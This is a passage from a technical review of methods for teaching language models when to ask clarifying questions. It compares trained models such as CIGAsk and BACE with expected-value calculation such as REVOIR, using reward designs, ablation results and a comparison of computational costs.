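The decision *whether* to ask comes mainly from another reward, which depends on human labels. If the label says that a request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the label says that the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering. The model also earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC:

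| Version | Accuracy (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for helpful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward based on labels | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the labels, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. The reward for helpful replies improved its questions but wasn't enough on its own for the model to learn when to ask. The labels also mark only which requests have more than one reading, and for some of those a hedge or a good guess may be better than a question.

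Keeping the scoring model fixed made a large difference. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, accuracy fell to 0.607. The scoring then changes whenever the model does, so the model has no steady target.

They also trained Gemma 2 9B, the model that Berant and colleagues had used. CIGAsk reached an accuracy of 0.774, compared with 0.726 for the earlier method. It asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, while the earlier method asked about 42.9% and 20.6%. These rates don't fairly compare how well the two methods decide when to ask, because the earlier figures are averages over several penalties for asking. A model that rarely asks when a question carries a 20-point penalty is doing what its prompt requires, and when there is no penalty, asking about a clear request does little harm.

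### Training compared with calculation at the time of use

The few direct comparisons between the two approaches have mixed results. REVOIR beat a fine-tuned policy on the breakfast test, while the trained model in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* beat Uncertainty of Thoughts, a search method that doesn't weigh asking against answering by expected reward. In both cases, the researchers had designed the winning method themselves.

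The clearest advantage of training is speed. A trained model needs one call to write its question or answer, while Dong and colleagues' algorithm needs 17 and REVOIR as many as 313 by the earlier count. But training itself requires a lot of computation. For AmbigQA, Berant and colleagues' settings imply at least 192 conversations for each of 1,776 requests in each of three rounds, about a million in total. At two to four model calls per conversation, that is as many calls as REVOIR would use for about 6,500 to 13,000 decisions, not counting the computation for updating the model. A popular assistant would make that many decisions almost immediately, but a specialized tool with a few dozen users might take years.

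Calculating the expected rewards makes it easier to adapt to a new penalty for asking, at least in principle, because the developer only has to change one number. In practice, errors in the estimates can outweigh the change, as when GPT-4.1 asked almost as many questions at five times the penalty. Most trained models learn a fixed penalty during training. To test other penalties, Song and colleagues had to train RO-PnR again, and the versions with penalties of 0.03 and 0.05 both averaged exactly three turns.

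Berant and colleagues' model is the exception, and it could also adapt to higher stakes, because making a correct answer ten times as valuable has the same effect on the best choice as dividing both costs by ten. Berant and colleagues showed that the model adjusts between the costs used in training, but it might choose poorly when a cost is far outside that range. A new consideration, such as a deadline or the risk of an irreversible action, would require new training, whereas if the choice were calculated, a designer could add the consideration to the reward.

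Both approaches depend on simulated users, but a trained model keeps what it learned from a bad one. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which had played the user in CIGAsk's training, with smaller models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the user, accuracy fell only from 0.795 to 0.783. With Qwen2.5-3B, it fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight cases, the 3B model's reply matched the assigned intent only once, while the 7B model's matched every time. A model that gets useless replies in training learns to ask less, and a better simulated user can't reverse this after training. The developer can replace the simulated user in a calculation at any time.

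Training on simulated users can nevertheless carry over to people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask users about images they wanted it to create. They removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the model had to ask about important things early, even though questions carried no explicit penalty. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, people using the trained assistant produced images closer to a reference picture, answered fewer questions and spent less time than people using the original model. The task suits this kind of training because people could see exactly what they wanted in the reference picture.

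A calculation also leaves a record that a developer can check. REVOIR's record includes the intents, their probabilities, the imagined replies and the score of each draft answer, so the developer can see whether REVOIR missed an intent or misread a reply. The same kind of record revealed the overvalued questions in the animal game. A model that had learned the same error in training would have asked those questions without leaving a record of why. A developer can vary the penalties in such a model's prompt and see when its behavior changes, but can't see which replies it predicted. RO-PnR is trained to write an estimate of the user's beliefs before it acts, but not the two values it is supposed to compare.

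*When to Ask, When to Answer* combines the two approaches in a system called BACE, which identifies the product a shopper has in mind. At each turn, a language model with fixed weights drafts one question and one answer. A small trained component, the chooser, estimates the value of each, and the system sends the one with the higher estimate. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely products left, answering is worth 0 on average, while asking a question that reveals the right product is worth 0.9.

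The chooser learns from whole conversations, so its estimates include the benefit of later questions without any search. It chose the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods. A developer can read both values and the list of products not yet ruled out, but not the replies that the chooser predicts. The learned values also include the penalty of 0.1. A chooser that predicted the reward of the final answer and the number of questions separately could apply a new penalty without further training.
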